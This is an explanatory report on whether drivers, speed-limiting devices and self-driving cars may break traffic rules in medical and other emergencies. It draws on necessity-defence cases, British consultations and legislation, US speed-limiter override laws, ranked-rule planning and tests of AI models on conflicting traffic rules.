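Nobody could establish afterwards whether his wife's life had been in danger, so the judges gave him the benefit of the doubt. They found it harder to accept that he had headed for home, when a hospital in Winterthur was about 11 km away and home was roughly three times as far. He said he did not know the city and feared a long wait in the emergency department. The judges found this odd, since hospitals treat acute heart patients first, but they believed he had thought so at the time, and they did not expect much of someone choosing under such pressure.

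The prosecution argued that anyone driving that fast creates a high risk of killing people, which one patient's life cannot outweigh. The judges answered that the wife faced a concrete danger and other road users only an abstract one. The motorway was dry and quiet, without pedestrians or oncoming traffic, and they accepted that the driver had reached 200 km/h only briefly. But they ruled that he only just met the conditions. He would probably have lost if he had driven that way through a town.

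*Rechtfertigung der Geschwindigkeitsüberschreitung durch Notstand* (2021), a note in the traffic law journal *Verkehrsrecht aktuell*, describes a German doctor who lost his case after speeding to hospital with his pregnant wife in a life-threatening emergency. He expected an ambulance to take 15 minutes, and he wanted to spare the ambulance service, which had to disinfect its vehicles after each call during the pandemic. The appeal court in Düsseldorf agreed with the trial court that he could have called an ambulance, and that speeding was therefore not a suitable way to avert the danger. This seems harsh if he could have reached the hospital within those 15 minutes, though an ambulance crew could have started treatment on arrival.

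Austrian courts also expect drivers to consider an ambulance. Under a ruling summarised by the legal database JUSLINE, a driver who takes a seriously ill person to hospital without checking whether an ambulance is available cannot rely on necessity. But UVS Oberösterreich (2003), an administrative tribunal, dropped a speeding case against a driver whose spouse had throat cancer and feared suffocating during a coughing fit.

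In England, James Pipe had waited more than half an hour for an ambulance when he decided to drive a 14-year-old boy with a serious football injury to hospital. Police recorded him at 106 mph. The magistrates convicted him because they thought his defence could succeed only if the injury was life-threatening. No5's *Phil Williams defends acquitted mercy dash motorist* (2012), from the barristers' chambers that represented him, reports that the High Court quashed the conviction. LCCSA's *James Pipe v Director of Public Prosecutions* (2012), a solicitors' association summary, explains that the magistrates had used the wrong legal test and might have decided differently under the right one. The judge did not order a rehearing, so no court found that driving at 106 mph had been necessary.

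Once an English driver raises the defence, the prosecution has to disprove it, according to *Director of Public Prosecutions v Mullally*. But a driver's sincere belief that there is an emergency is not always enough. In *Director of Public Prosecutions v Ubhi*, a man who had been drinking drove his sister to hospital after she hit her head. The judge asked whether a reasonable person would have treated the situation as a genuine medical emergency, which depended partly on what the hospital found. LCCSA's *Director of Public Prosecutions v Hicks* (2002) describes a driver over the alcohol limit who went to buy medicine for an ill daughter. The defence failed because either the daughter was in no serious danger or the medicine would not have removed it.

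A small breach is not automatically excusable. In *Davies v Crown Prosecution Service (Bradford)*, a diabetic driver who expected his blood sugar to drop dangerously sped up so that he could pull over and take glucose. He was doing 37 mph in a 30 mph limit. He pleaded guilty and asked the court not to endorse his licence, but it refused.

American courts have been willing to consider the defence but have not readily granted it. In *People v. Morris*, a California court wrote that nobody should have to "bleed to death at the altar of the Vehicle Code", but held that the driver was not entitled to the defence. Drivers escaping a threat have had mixed results. Wisconsin Law Journal's *Appeals court reverses decision that put brakes on speeding ticket* (2013) reports on a woman who drove at more than 90 mph in a 55 mph zone and said that another vehicle was terrorising her. A trial court accepted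 her plea, but the appeal court reversed its decision. DriveSmartBC's *CASE LAW* describes a driver in British Columbia who drove at 81 km/h in a 50 km/h zone to get past someone who kept pulling in front of him and braking. He lost in traffic court but won on appeal.

Judges in these cases could ask whether an ambulance was available, how busy the road was and what the doctors found. A car's software would have to assess these factors within seconds, and some of the evidence does not exist until the patient reaches hospital.

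### Who could plead necessity when software drives

All these defendants were driving, so a driver who overrides a soft limit, or who takes over from a Level 2 or Level 3 system and speeds, is in the same legal position. The case is harder when the car exceeds the limit while the software is driving.

A robotaxi passenger would rarely need to plead the emergency as a defence, because someone who is not driving does not normally commit the offence of speeding. At most, prosecutors might argue that the passenger had encouraged the offence. The car is not a legal person, so it cannot plead a defence. The defence would therefore matter mainly to the company, which decides what the software may do.

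The necessity defence fits a company poorly because it developed for people reacting to a danger in front of them. Engineers would have written an emergency speeding function months earlier, without knowing who would use it or on what road. A remote assistant who learned that a passenger was choking and told the car to speed up would be in a position closer to an ordinary driver's. Even then, a court might ask why the assistant had not sent an ambulance to meet the car. No court appears to have ruled on these questions.

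More important for the passenger, the defence protects only someone who has already broken a rule and gives nobody the right to make someone else break one. A passenger whose robotaxi keeps to a 40 mph limit could not use the defence to compel the company to go faster, even if a judge would have acquitted a human taxi driver of speeding.

### What the British Law Commissions asked

The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's *Automated Vehicles* (November 2018) opened a consultation on the law for self-driving cars. The two commissions, which advise on law reform, asked whether such cars should ever exceed the speed limit, mount the pavement or edge through pedestrians. They also proposed a new legal role, the "user-in-charge", for a person who does not count as the driver while the software drives but must be fit to take over afterwards.

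The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's *Automated Vehicles* (2019) analysed the 178 responses from carmakers, lawyers, insurers, safety groups, individuals and others. Not everyone answered every question.

| May the car… | Answers | Split |
|---|---|---|
| mount the pavement to let an emergency vehicle pass? | 124 | 70 said yes |
| mount the pavement to avoid a collision? | 124 | 64 said yes |
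| mount the pavement to keep traffic flowing? | 124 | 46 said yes |
| exceed the speed limit within accepted tolerances? | 123 | About 60 said never, and a similar number said sometimes |
| edge through pedestrians, at some risk of injuring one who does not move? | 125 | About 60 strongly opposed, about 30 in favour, mostly with conditions |

Supporters of letting automated cars mount the pavement mostly argued that the cars should have the same options as human drivers. The RAC Foundation, a motoring research charity, pointed out that people already accept a hierarchy of rules, in which a driver may pull into a bus lane to let an ambulance through. Opponents replied that a kerb can burst a tyre and that sensors may miss someone stepping out of a doorway. Several people who accepted mounting the pavement to make way for ambulances wanted cars to do it only at low speed. They had in mind cases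 like the fire engine and the Waymo that meet nose to nose on a narrow San Francisco street.

The speeding question concerned only small excesses over the limit, and nobody proposed letting cars go markedly faster on ordinary roads. "Accepted tolerances" referred to British police guidance, under which officers generally do not act until a driver exceeds the limit by 10% plus 2 mph. On a 40 mph road, that allows 46 mph, which would save about two and a half minutes over 13 miles.

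The Parliamentary Advisory Council for Transport Safety opposed any speeding beyond brief variations on hills. It said the tolerances exist because measuring equipment is imprecise and police concentrate on serious offenders. It also doubted that a manufacturer that had deliberately programmed a car to break the law could escape liability after a crash. Transport Systems Catapult, a research centre, predicted that any tolerance would become the new limit as manufacturers competed for customers.

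Those who would allow some speeding mentioned finishing an overtaking manoeuvre, avoiding sharp braking where the limit drops, and keeping up with other traffic. In an RAC poll of 2,201 motorists, 85% supported exceeding the limit in the interests of safety and 68% supported it to maintain traffic flow. Support was stronger than among the consultation's respondents, but the poll covered only motorists, not the pedestrians and cyclists they might hit.

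None of the arguments about speeding that the commissions summarised concerned a sick passenger. The International Underwriting Association came closest. It accepted speeding to complete a safe overtake but said a car should never exceed the limit at a user's request. An emergency journey would almost always begin with such a request.

Many respondents found the question about edging through pedestrians shocking, and disability groups feared for people who could not see the car or move aside. Charles Fox, who studies how automated vehicles and pedestrians interact, defended the idea with game theory. If people learn that a car will always stop for them, they can take priority every time, and the car makes no progress. Fox concluded that the car must pose some small but credible threat. The same reasoning applies to attackers, who can hold a robotaxi in place by standing in front of it. But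 a car that threatened to push forward would also threaten a blind pedestrian or a child, and it might not be able to tell them from an attacker.

On several of these questions, respondents wanted the person in the car to decide. London's Metropolitan Police thought that a vehicle should always obey the law and that any deviation was "a matter solely for the user-in-charge". This is workable for a private car with a qualified adult at the wheel, but it doesn't help robotaxi passengers.

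### The Automated Vehicles Act 2024

In 2019 the commissions left the three questions open and encouraged the government to consider a forum in which developers and regulators could adapt the road rules together. They found wide agreement that a user-in-charge should not be liable for driving offences committed while the software drives, and that regulators should instead be able to penalise the company that vouched for the software.

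Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a user-in-charge is generally immune from prosecution for the way the car drives itself, and the company behind the system answers to the regulator. Someone who takes the wheel to exceed the speed limit gives up that immunity and would have to rely on the defence of necessity, like any other driver.

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 does not list situations in which a car may speed or mount the pavement. Ministers can authorise a car only if it can drive itself "safely and legally", but the Act defines "legally" as having an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction, so a car that is capable of breaking a rule can still be authorised. A fleet that sped on a few verified emergency journeys a year might therefore qualify, although the Act does not require companies to offer this.

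Parliament left the detail to a statement of safety principles, which ministers must write with the aim of making automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Department for Transport began gathering evidence for the statement in June 2025. Like the UN's competent-driver standard, this benchmark leaves it unclear whether a car may speed for a passenger in an emergency.

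### The case for a firm limit

A speeding driver endangers people who had no say in the decision. *The Moral Case for Intelligent Speed Adaptation* (2018), by the philosopher Jilles Smids, defends speed-limiting technology. The most important ground for such a defence is the danger to others. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving concluded in 2017 that the people who create the risks of travel must not sacrifice uninvolved people. On this view, the patient's relatives may accept a greater risk for themselves but not for a cyclist on the same road.

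However, slightly raising a stranger's risk is different from sacrificing them. Every car journey slightly raises the risk to strangers, and moderate speeding on a clear road probably causes a death only once in several hundred thousand emergency journeys. Strangers also have a reason to tolerate this risk, since any of them could someday need an emergency journey. This argument is persuasive for someone driving at 50 mph on an empty 40 mph road, but much weaker for someone running red lights in a town, where particular pedestrians may be in as immediate danger as the patient.

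Frightened people also misjudge emergencies. The Zürich driver passed up the nearer hospital and thought he was doing 140 or 150 km/h when the camera recorded 200. *Is speeding an emergency*, a note by the law firm Plunkett Cooney, describes a Michigan driver who was rushing a gunshot victim to hospital at between 90 and 160 mph. The car hit a pothole within 300 feet of the hospital and rolled over at least eight times.

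These cases support capping how far a driver can exceed the limit more than they support removing the override, because a cap would have prevented both speeds and still allowed a modest increase.

People might also invent emergencies. Police in Düsseldorf stopped a woman driving 124 km/h in a 60 km/h zone who said that a numb thumb had given her a panic attack and she was on her way to hospital. An ambulance crew could not confirm her symptoms, and Ddorf-Aktuell's *Düsseldorf* calls the emergency a pretext. She may have been lying, but a panic attack can also pass before the crew arrives. Abuse would probably be common if overriding the software had no consequences for the driver, since most participants in the German virtual reality study confirmed an illegal stop just to save a minute.

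Police and courts can deal with false claims of an emergency afterwards, as they do now, and a car that records each override would give them better evidence. Enforcement deters people who expect to be caught, but it doesn't help anyone already injured by a driver who made a false claim. The case for a limit that drivers cannot override is therefore strongest where pedestrians are close and speeds are high enough to kill them.

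### The case for a human last word

Lawmakers cannot list every emergency in advance. *Smart Automotive Technology Adherence to the Law* (McLachlan, Neil and colleagues, 2021) contrasts the rules for manufacturers, which are precise and fairly easy to turn into code, with the rules for drivers, which rely on vague terms such as "reasonable care and attention". These terms allow for unforeseen events, but applying them requires knowledge of the physical and social world. Engineers who build a speed limit into a car take one precise rule from the drivers' set and leave out the vaguer law that qualifies it, including the necessity defence.

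Opponents of exceptions argue that better software would avoid the emergencies. The Parliamentary Advisory Council said this about cars that need to "speed out of danger". The argument is a good one for an overtaking manoeuvre that the car should never have begun, but it fails for a heart attack, which no driving software can prevent.

Usually only the person in the car knows the reason for hurrying. A parent can see that a child has stopped breathing, while the car's outward-facing sensors register only an open road. But the software may have better information about the risk, because it measures the car's speed exactly and can detect a cyclist behind the driver's shoulder. The Zürich driver could judge his wife's condition better than the car could, but he was poor at judging how fast he was going. This favours letting the person decide whether to hurry while the car continues to warn about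 hazards and brake for them.

Some people value control for its own sake. The German commission considered it ethically questionable to oblige people to use fully automated transport if this meant submitting to technological imperatives. A driver who may never exceed the speed limit, even to save a life, has some reason to object on these grounds. But autonomy mainly covers risks that people take for themselves, and speeding endangers others. The objection is also weaker from a robotaxi passenger who chose the service and could have called an ambulance, although choosing a robotaxi would mean less in a city where they had replaced other taxis.

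*Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, a 2020 report by an expert group appointed by the European Commission, treats traffic rules as a means to road safety. When a rule conflicts with safety, the report recommends that policymakers consider changing the rule, letting the car break it, or handing control to a person who can decide. The third option leaves the moral choice with a human, but it is possible only if the car has controls and an occupant fit to use them.

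### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) proposed two conditions for meaningful human control. The tracking condition requires a system's behaviour to respond to the relevant human reasons. The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and recognise their own moral responsibility for what it does.

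A car with a hard limit of 40 mph would drive no faster for a passenger who is bleeding heavily than for a healthy one, so it does not track the passenger's medical need. It does track the lawmakers' reason for setting the limit, which is to protect other people. But lawmakers also accept necessity as a defence, so a car that never exceeds the limit does not reflect the whole of the law.

A car with a soft limit satisfies the tracking condition to a greater degree because it responds to a driver who knows about the emergency, even though the car itself is no better at detecting it. But it responds just as readily to a driver with a bad reason or no reason, as the fatal crash in Katy showed. Whether a soft limit counts as better control depends on whose reasons are relevant, and the theory does not settle how to weigh a patient's reasons against a pedestrian's.

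Tracing gives a different result. In the car with the soft limit, the driver who presses the pedal is clearly responsible for the speed. In the car with the hard limit, whoever chose to prevent overrides is responsible, perhaps a manager at the manufacturer or a legislator. If that person understood that the car would someday keep to the limit with a dying passenger aboard, and accepted responsibility for that, the car could meet the tracing condition while failing to track the passenger's reason. If nobody had considered the possibility, the car would fail both conditions. A company could improve tracing just by recording who made the decision and why, without changing how the car responds in an emergency.

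### What experts would have the car do

In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 specialists in automated vehicles to find out which reasons a car should track. Twelve worked in universities and six in industry. The researchers sorted the answers into 13 categories of reasons, including safety, legal compliance, efficiency, comfort and fairness.

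The experts then watched a video in which an automated car carrying a passenger to an important meeting came up behind a cyclist travelling at half the car's speed. Solid double yellow lines prohibited overtaking. The opposite lane was empty, but no safe passing zone was in sight.

At least six experts said the car should overtake the cyclist, even if this meant crossing the lines. They argued that staying behind could hold up traffic, stress the cyclist and tempt other drivers into taking risks. The only expert who said the car should stay behind was also the only specialist in the law on automated vehicles. Five expected a human driver to take over and pass the cyclist, often to avoid being late.

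Suryana and colleagues conclude that the experts treated safety as non-negotiable and legal compliance as conditional. One expert thought a car should match the speed of surrounding traffic, even above the posted limit, if strict compliance would be more dangerous. But some experts cited safety as a reason to stay behind the cyclist, while others cited it as a reason to overtake.

They also disagreed about the law. One assumed that British rules applied, which allow drivers to cross a solid line to pass a cyclist travelling at 10 mph or less, so the car might not have broken any rule. A specific exception written into the law is easier to program than a general duty to use good judgement.

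The interviews are useful evidence of how specialists reason, but they are a weak basis for policy. The researchers recruited the first experts through their own professional networks and asked mainly what the car would do, so only some interviewees said what it should do. Members of the public may be less forgiving than the specialists. In the British experiments on blame, people blamed software more than a human driver for illegally crossing solid lines.

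The passenger in the video was only late for work, and the experts generally ranked efficiency below safety. A hospital trip involves both, because arriving sooner can make the patient safer. A car that put safety first would still need a way to compare the patient's risk with the cyclist's.

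## Designs that leave room for emergencies

Lawmakers in several American states have had to decide how often convicted speeders may override a hard speed limit. These drivers must fit their cars with an aftermarket ISA device. European ISA must let the driver override it by pressing hard on the accelerator, but the aftermarket device does not. WTOP's *New Virginia law lets judges put the brakes on extreme speeders* describes a demonstration in which the driver pressed the accelerator fully. An alarm sounded, but the car stayed at 25 mph on one street and 45 mph on another.

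### Rationed and recorded overrides

Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 1596* (2025) requires a speed-limiting device to hold a car to the posted limit but to let it go faster on up to three "occasions" in each calendar month. Lawmakers did not define an occasion, so the allowance could mean three bursts of a few seconds or three entire trips. The law covers people who want to keep driving after the state suspends their licence for reckless driving, or for repeated violations that include excessive speeding. It takes effect in January 2029, according to Axios' *Speed-limiting tech coming for high-risk drivers in Washington* (2025).

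They did require drivers to use the override only within the limits of an older traffic rule, Washington State Legislature's *Minimum speed regulation* (2023), which lets a driver exceed the speed limit to pass a slower vehicle, and only for as long as a safe pass requires. The rule has no exception for emergencies, so a parent who used the override to reach a hospital would be speeding unlawfully, even though the device had allowed it, and would need the necessity defence. On the 40 mph road, driving at 50 would count as "excessive speeding", which Washington defines as at least 10 mph over a limit of 40 or less.

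Washington does not require anyone to report overrides to the state. The device company must keep its data secure and needs a court order to share anything except records of installation and removal. A driver who had a real emergency could ask a court for the data, which might confirm when the override happened but not why.

Virginia's programme began on July 1, 2026. Judges may order a speed limiter for reckless driving and must do so for speeds above 100 mph, according to Boleman (2026), in *Virginia enacts first-of-its-kind speed limiter program for reckless drivers*. The statute, Code of Virginia's *Establishment of Intelligent Speed Assistance Program; penalty* (2026), does not mention overrides, although it requires that devices "not impede the safe operation of the motor vehicle". The limit on overrides comes from VASAP, the agency that runs the programme, whose *Intelligent Speed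 Assistance Program (ISAP) Client Portal* allows two per "drive cycle", from starting the engine to switching it off. Taken literally, that definition would let a driver who had used both overrides get two more by stopping and restarting the engine.

That would rarely be worth the stop. On the 40 mph road, driving at 50 mph for 30 seconds saves 7.5 seconds, so two such overrides would save 15 seconds. Driving the whole 13 miles at 50 mph would save almost four minutes.

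| Place | Override | Records |
|---|---|---|
| Washington State, from January 2029 | Three occasions a month, lawful only for passing | The device company needs a court order to share them |
| Virginia, since July 2026 | Two per drive | The state can receive the log within 24 hours, and courts can use it |
| District of Columbia | An "emergency override", limited in time and speed | Not specified in the city's guidance to drivers |
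| Maryland, programme due by October 2027 | None in the law | Destroyed within 30 days |
| Model law for US states | Up to 5 mph over the limit, for a total time that each state sets | Date, time and duration of each override |

Only the District of Columbia presents its override as an emergency feature. Drivers cannot switch the ISA system off, but the override lets the car exceed the speed limit for a short time and up to a certain speed, according to DC DMV's *ISA Program Frequently Asked Questions*, which gives neither figure.

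The model law is the *Model Intelligent Speed Assistance Act* (2026), written by AAMVA, the association of North American licensing agencies. A driver who could use its 5 mph margin for the whole 13 miles would save a little over two minutes. States are likely to set a much shorter total, because the drafters wanted the excess to be "brief" and "temporary".

Short overrides of this kind suit a sudden hazard, provided the driver can reach the control in time. They could also help someone fleeing another vehicle, but would rarely be needed to escape someone on foot, since a car at 25 mph already outruns nearly everyone. For emergency drives to the hospital, a state would do better to allow fewer overrides and let each one last the whole trip. Most families would need far fewer than three such trips a month. But a driver with a record of speeding could then speed for many minutes with one dishonest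 use, so a long override would need a cap on speed and a review afterwards.

Under a monthly ration, a driver who uses all three overrides on slow lorries in the first week has none left if a child stops breathing in the second. A device could avoid this by allowing a fourth override and reporting it automatically, so that the driver has to explain it.

Review depends on records, which states handle very differently. Virginia's records are the easiest to check. But VASAP lists speeding as a violation, and a device that detects it can trigger a recall, which gives the driver five business days to bring the car in. The agency does not explain whether a permitted override counts as a violation, so drivers who fear that it does may hesitate to use one in an emergency. Drivers are also responsible for everything the device records, even when a spouse borrows the car to take someone to hospital.

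Maryland's lawmakers gave more weight to privacy. Maryland General Assembly's *House Bill 107* requires the state and its contractors to destroy the data within 30 days, so a driver who is prosecuted later may no longer have the evidence. New York City's pilot covers cars with at least 16 school-zone speed camera violations in a year. Its law keeps device data out of court except to check that drivers comply with the programme, according to Streetsblog NYC's *State Lawmakers Pass Gov. Hochul’s ‘Stop Super Speeders’ Proposal* (2026). This protects drivers from having the data used against them, but may also stop them from using it to prove that they sped only once, on the way to an emergency department.

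None of these laws requires the device to record a reason. Such a requirement would be simple to add. Once the car has parked, the device could prompt the driver for a short spoken explanation, and an official could compare it with a hospital record.

No results from these programmes are available yet. In mid-July, Boleman could not confirm that any Virginia judge had enrolled a driver. The state was then working from interim guidance, VASAP's *Intelligent Speed Assistance Program* (2026). Later that month, VASAP's *Notice of Intended Regulatory Action* (2026) announced plans for a permanent regulation, which could change the allowance. Maryland must report on its pilot by the end of 2030, but lawmakers asked for counts of participants, not of overrides. Miletich's *Pritzker signs plan requiring speed control devices for reckless drivers* reports that Illinois has also passed a law, for drivers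 who commit two offences in a year. Georgia's governor vetoed a similar bill.

If a device delayed a patient, the family might struggle to hold anyone liable. The model law protects the state from claims for deaths that result from the device's operation, and both the model law and Washington's law largely protect carmakers and dealers. However, the model law lets an agency modify the requirement in cases of unforeseen "undue hardship", which might help a participant whose child later develops a dangerous illness.

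### Guarding against a mistaken press

The pedal alone cannot override the devices for convicted speeders, so a driver who mistakes the accelerator for the brake stays within the limit, a benefit the designers may not have intended. A soft limit yields to the pedal, which a driver may press because of an urgent decision or by mistake, as the fatal crash in Katy, Texas, showed.

Engineers can separate deliberate overrides from accidental ones by moving the override to a button, as New York City did for its fleet. A driver stamping on a pedal will rarely press a button by accident. But a button takes longer to find than the pedal under the driver's foot, which is a serious drawback when a lorry is drifting into the lane. A compromise would let the pedal override the limit by 10 or 15 mph, for example, and require the button for anything more. That margin would cover most hazards and a sensible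 drive to hospital, and the pedal alone could not have taken a car to 70 mph on a residential street.

Another approach is to check for obstacles before limiting acceleration. UN Regulation No. 175 sets requirements for systems that do this when a driver floors the accelerator of a stationary car with an obstacle just in front of it. Japan will require such systems on new car models from 2028. They address a common accident, in which a driver leaving a parking space hits a shopfront, but a system that works only from a standstill would not help once the car is moving.

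Extending the check to moving cars would be harder, because the software would have to judge whether the driver is pressing the accelerator deliberately. A sudden full press towards a wall, with no steering, is almost certainly a mistake. But a driver trapped between the barriers of a level crossing also has an obstacle ahead and has a strong reason to press the pedal fully. So does a driver with an attacker in front of the car, although most people would want the software to intervene in that case. One solution is to restore power if the driver lifts their foot and presses again. A driver who has confused the pedals tends to keep pressing the wrong one harder, while one who is accelerating deliberately can follow an instruction on the screen. This would take about a second, which is a short delay on a level crossing if the train is still some way off.

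Such a check need not weaken the European override. European rules bar manufacturers from requiring drivers to floor the pedal to override ISA, so a car could check sudden full presses and still respond immediately to a firm, partial one.

### Choosing a speed in advance

In a supervised Level 2 car, the driver can decide how fast to travel before the software has to. Tesla's profiles let a driver who is too ill or distracted to drive well travel faster while still getting help with steering, which made them useful on the Georgia journey. They help less in a sudden hazard, when the driver needs to use the pedals and steering wheel.

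Most people who choose a fast profile are not in an emergency, and the profile stays on for the next trip unless they change it. A manufacturer could offer an emergency profile that ends when the car parks, sends its log to the owner and cannot be used while passing schools. Nobody seems to have compared such a profile with driving by hand, although a simulator could show whether frightened drivers make fewer mistakes when the software steers.

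The company operating a robotaxi chooses its driving style. In 2025 Waymo made its cars more assertive so they would hesitate less and hold up traffic less often. That September, police in San Bruno, California, stopped one after an illegal U-turn but could not write a ticket because it had no human driver. A more assertive car may lose less time at junctions on the way to hospital, and other drivers may find it harder to take advantage of. But the style applies to every trip, and a passenger cannot ask the car to drive more assertively when someone falls ill.

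### How ranked rules work

A self-driving car needs a way to decide which rule to break when it can't follow them all. Engineers can give it a ranked list of rules, sometimes called a rulebook. Several times a second, software called the planner generates many possible trajectories, each a path with a speed at every point. It scores each one against every rule. A score of zero means the trajectory follows the rule, and a higher score means a worse violation, such as more seconds over a solid line.

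To compare two trajectories, the planner starts with the highest rule. If one has a lower score there, it wins, whatever happens further down the list. If they tie, the planner moves to the next rule. In symbols, trajectory *x* beats trajectory *y* if

vᵢ(x) < vᵢ(y) at the first rule *i* on which their scores differ

where vᵢ is the score for rule *i*. The winner is the "minimal violation" trajectory. It may still break rules, but no available alternative does better in this order. A car facing a broken-down lorry can therefore cross a solid line when the only other choice is to hit the lorry.

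The usual alternative to ranking the rules is to give each one a weight and add up the weighted scores. Adding is flexible, but the weights are hard to explain to a court, and enough small gains in comfort or speed can outweigh something serious. A ranking prevents this and lets a regulator read the priorities directly.

Ranking has the opposite weakness, because the smallest difference on a higher rule outweighs any benefit on a lower one. If the top rule were "minimise the risk to others", the car would never speed for a dying passenger, and might hardly move at all, because any extra speed adds a little risk. Engineers therefore set thresholds below which a risk counts as zero. Much of the moral trade-off between patients and pedestrians then depends on these thresholds, which are far less visible than the order of the rules.

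### A worked example

Suppose a driverless car has a mile of a 40 mph road ahead. Hedges and bends mean its sensors can confirm only the next 55 metres are clear. The planner considers three trajectories, at steady speeds of 40, 50 and 60 mph, and applies four rules:

1. Do not hit anyone the sensors have detected.
2. Be able to stop within the distance that is known to be clear.
3. Keep to the speed limit.
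4. Do not delay the passengers.

If the car takes half a second to react and then brakes hard, at 7 m/s², it needs about 32 metres to stop from 40 mph, 47 from 50 mph and 65 from 60 mph. The delay is measured against the 60 mph case.

| Rule | 40 mph | 50 mph | 60 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Predicted collisions | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Metres short of a safe stop | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 3. Speed over the limit | 0 | 10 mph | 20 mph |
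| 4. Delay | 30 seconds | 12 seconds | 0 |

On an ordinary trip, all three trajectories tie on the first rule. The second rule eliminates the 60 mph trajectory and the third rule eliminates the 50 mph one, so the car drives at 40 mph and the planner never applies the fourth rule.

When a passenger declares a medical emergency, the software swaps the last two rules, so that avoiding delay ranks above obeying the speed limit. The second rule still eliminates 60 mph. Of the remaining two speeds, 50 mph causes less delay, so the car chooses it and breaks the limit by 10 mph. If a child then steps out 40 metres ahead, the first rule takes priority and the car brakes despite the emergency. The child was not there when the car confirmed that the road was clear, so the car is travelling at 50 mph and cannot stop in time, although it could have from 40 mph.

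The result depends on details that engineers would have to justify. On a straight road with a clear view of 70 metres, the same ranking would lead the car to drive at 60 mph, so a real system would also need a maximum speed for emergencies. The second rule would have to account for people who might step out from behind parked cars, as well as those already in view.

The same method can handle the other kinds of emergency. In a sudden hazard, the car can break a lower-priority rule without anyone declaring an emergency, because its sensors detect the danger. In the case of a threat, a declaration could let the car cross a red light after checking that the junction is clear. The rule against hitting people would still take priority, so an attacker could stop the car from leaving by standing directly in front of it.

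Engineers have tested ranked rules mainly in simulation and on recordings of ordinary driving. No robotaxi company appears to let passengers reorder the rules.

### Who would verify the declaration

Passengers who are just late could press the same button. The German virtual reality experiment suggests that asking for confirmation would stop few of them, so someone outside the car would have to check whether there is an emergency.

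There is time for this check on an emergency journey because the car keeps moving. If the check takes one minute and the car travels at 40 mph instead of 50 during it, the passenger loses only 12 seconds. The company's remote staff could do the check by looking through the cabin camera and speaking to the passenger. An emergency dispatcher would be a better judge, since dispatchers question callers about symptoms every day, have no interest in pleasing a customer and can decide whether to send an ambulance instead. The company could connect the call and share the car's position, and the dispatcher could then approve the faster ranking for that one trip.

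This would give dispatchers the new burden of authorising a danger to other road users on the word of someone they cannot examine. Some illnesses are also hard to confirm by phone, and a patient who cannot speak may have nobody to speak for them. The approval should therefore expire when the vehicle reaches the hospital, and the company should keep a recording of the call and the driving log so that false claims can lead to a fine.

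A threat to a passenger leaves less time to confirm the emergency. Outside cameras could show that someone is trying the doors, but a robber already in the car could declare an emergency to escape the police. False claims would be less useful if the car could only drive a short distance to a well-lit place, with staff still connected.

### How well AI models handle conflicting rules

A ranked list covers only the rules and conflicts that engineers thought of. Some developers hope that general AI models, which combine text and images, could reason about the rest. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DriveCombo*, tested 14 such models on traffic rules from five countries. They turned the rules into scenes in a driving simulator and wrote about 70,000 multiple-choice questions at five levels. The first level involves a single rule. The next three combine compatible rules, which concern fixed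 features such as signs, other road users, or both. At the fifth level, one rule requires an action and another forbids it, and the model has to choose the higher obligation. Such a conflict would arise if a driver had to pull over for an ambulance where stopping is banned.

The models became less accurate as the rules combined, and the drop was largest when the rules conflicted. Thirty human drivers answered sample questions from every level with more than 98% accuracy. The gap suggests that the models could apply many rules individually but could not reliably identify which should give way. Training on the benchmark's questions improved the models' answers considerably. It also reduced the error in planned routes by 17.3% in a separate test.

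The models included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025, so current ones may do better. The test is also weak evidence of what a car would do on the road, because the models chose from four written answers after seeing four still frames and didn't have to act within a fraction of a second. Ma and colleagues tested only conflicts between traffic rules. The harder conflict on an emergency journey is between a traffic rule and a passenger's medical need, such as a blocked airway, and no driving manual specifies how much speeding that need justifies.

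For now, it would be safer to leave the ranking to engineers and regulators and use the AI model to recognise the situation. A model that detects a passenger slumped against the door can alert staff without being allowed to exceed the speed limit.

### What a robotaxi passenger can do

Passengers in existing robotaxis can't control how the car applies traffic rules, but they have other tools that, depending on the patient, can save more time than speeding would.

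If someone in the car goes into cardiac arrest, the car should stop, because a companion cannot give proper chest compressions to a person in a car seat and needs to get the patient onto firm ground while a dispatcher gives instructions. The pull-over function allows this, and it also helps when there is smoke or fire in the cabin. People can misuse it only in minor ways, such as when a drunk passenger keeps stopping the car, but the car may take some time to find a safe place to stop.

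If the patient is breathing and a hospital is close, changing the destination is quicker. Unlike the driver of a private car, a companion in a robotaxi has both hands free and can talk to a dispatcher throughout the trip. The passenger has to choose a hospital with an emergency department, but an app that lists nearby hospitals by name may include clinics without one. A button marked "emergency department" would keep the passenger from choosing one of those clinics by mistake.

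On a longer trip, the best option may be to meet an ambulance on the way. Suppose a robotaxi is 13 miles from the hospital where the ambulance is based. If both travel at 40 mph, they meet after just under ten minutes, while the robotaxi alone would need 19.5 minutes to reach the hospital. The patient gets treatment almost ten minutes sooner, and the robotaxi doesn't have to exceed the speed limit.

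Someone has to coordinate such a meeting. The dispatcher has to know where the car is, and the car has to stop somewhere an ambulance can park, such as a petrol station, instead of at the first gap in the kerb. Remote assistance staff are well placed to arrange this because they can see the car's exact position and change its route. They could also unlock the doors for the crew. No company appears to have published a test of how long this takes, and the long waits during San Francisco's power cut show that relying on staff alone would be unwise. A direct link between the car and the emergency services would still work when hundreds of cars need help at once.

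These tools still offer little help to a passenger under threat. A "drive away" request that stayed within the ranked rules would be more useful, and passengers could misuse it only to make the car leave a place where it would otherwise have waited.

### How police and ambulance crews move a car

For patients outside the car, the main concern is how quickly emergency crews can move a robotaxi out of the way. Crews can ask the company's staff to move it or, with Waymo's cars, drive it themselves.

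Taking the wheel is dependable because it does not require the software to interpret the scene. But it requires a spare officer who knows the procedure, and at a mass shooting every officer has something more urgent to do. In Austin it took a minute and a half, and that is the closest there has been to a public test under real pressure. Regular drills with several blocked cars would show whether crews can do it faster.

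Keeping cars away from the scene avoids the problem. Since July 2026, California law has let emergency officials send robotaxi companies an electronic message that marks off an area. The company must direct its cars to leave or avoid the area within two minutes. On the night of the Austin shooting, such a system might have prevented the queue at Sixth and Guadalupe, which formed after the emergency began. It would have helped less with the car already stuck across Nueces Street.

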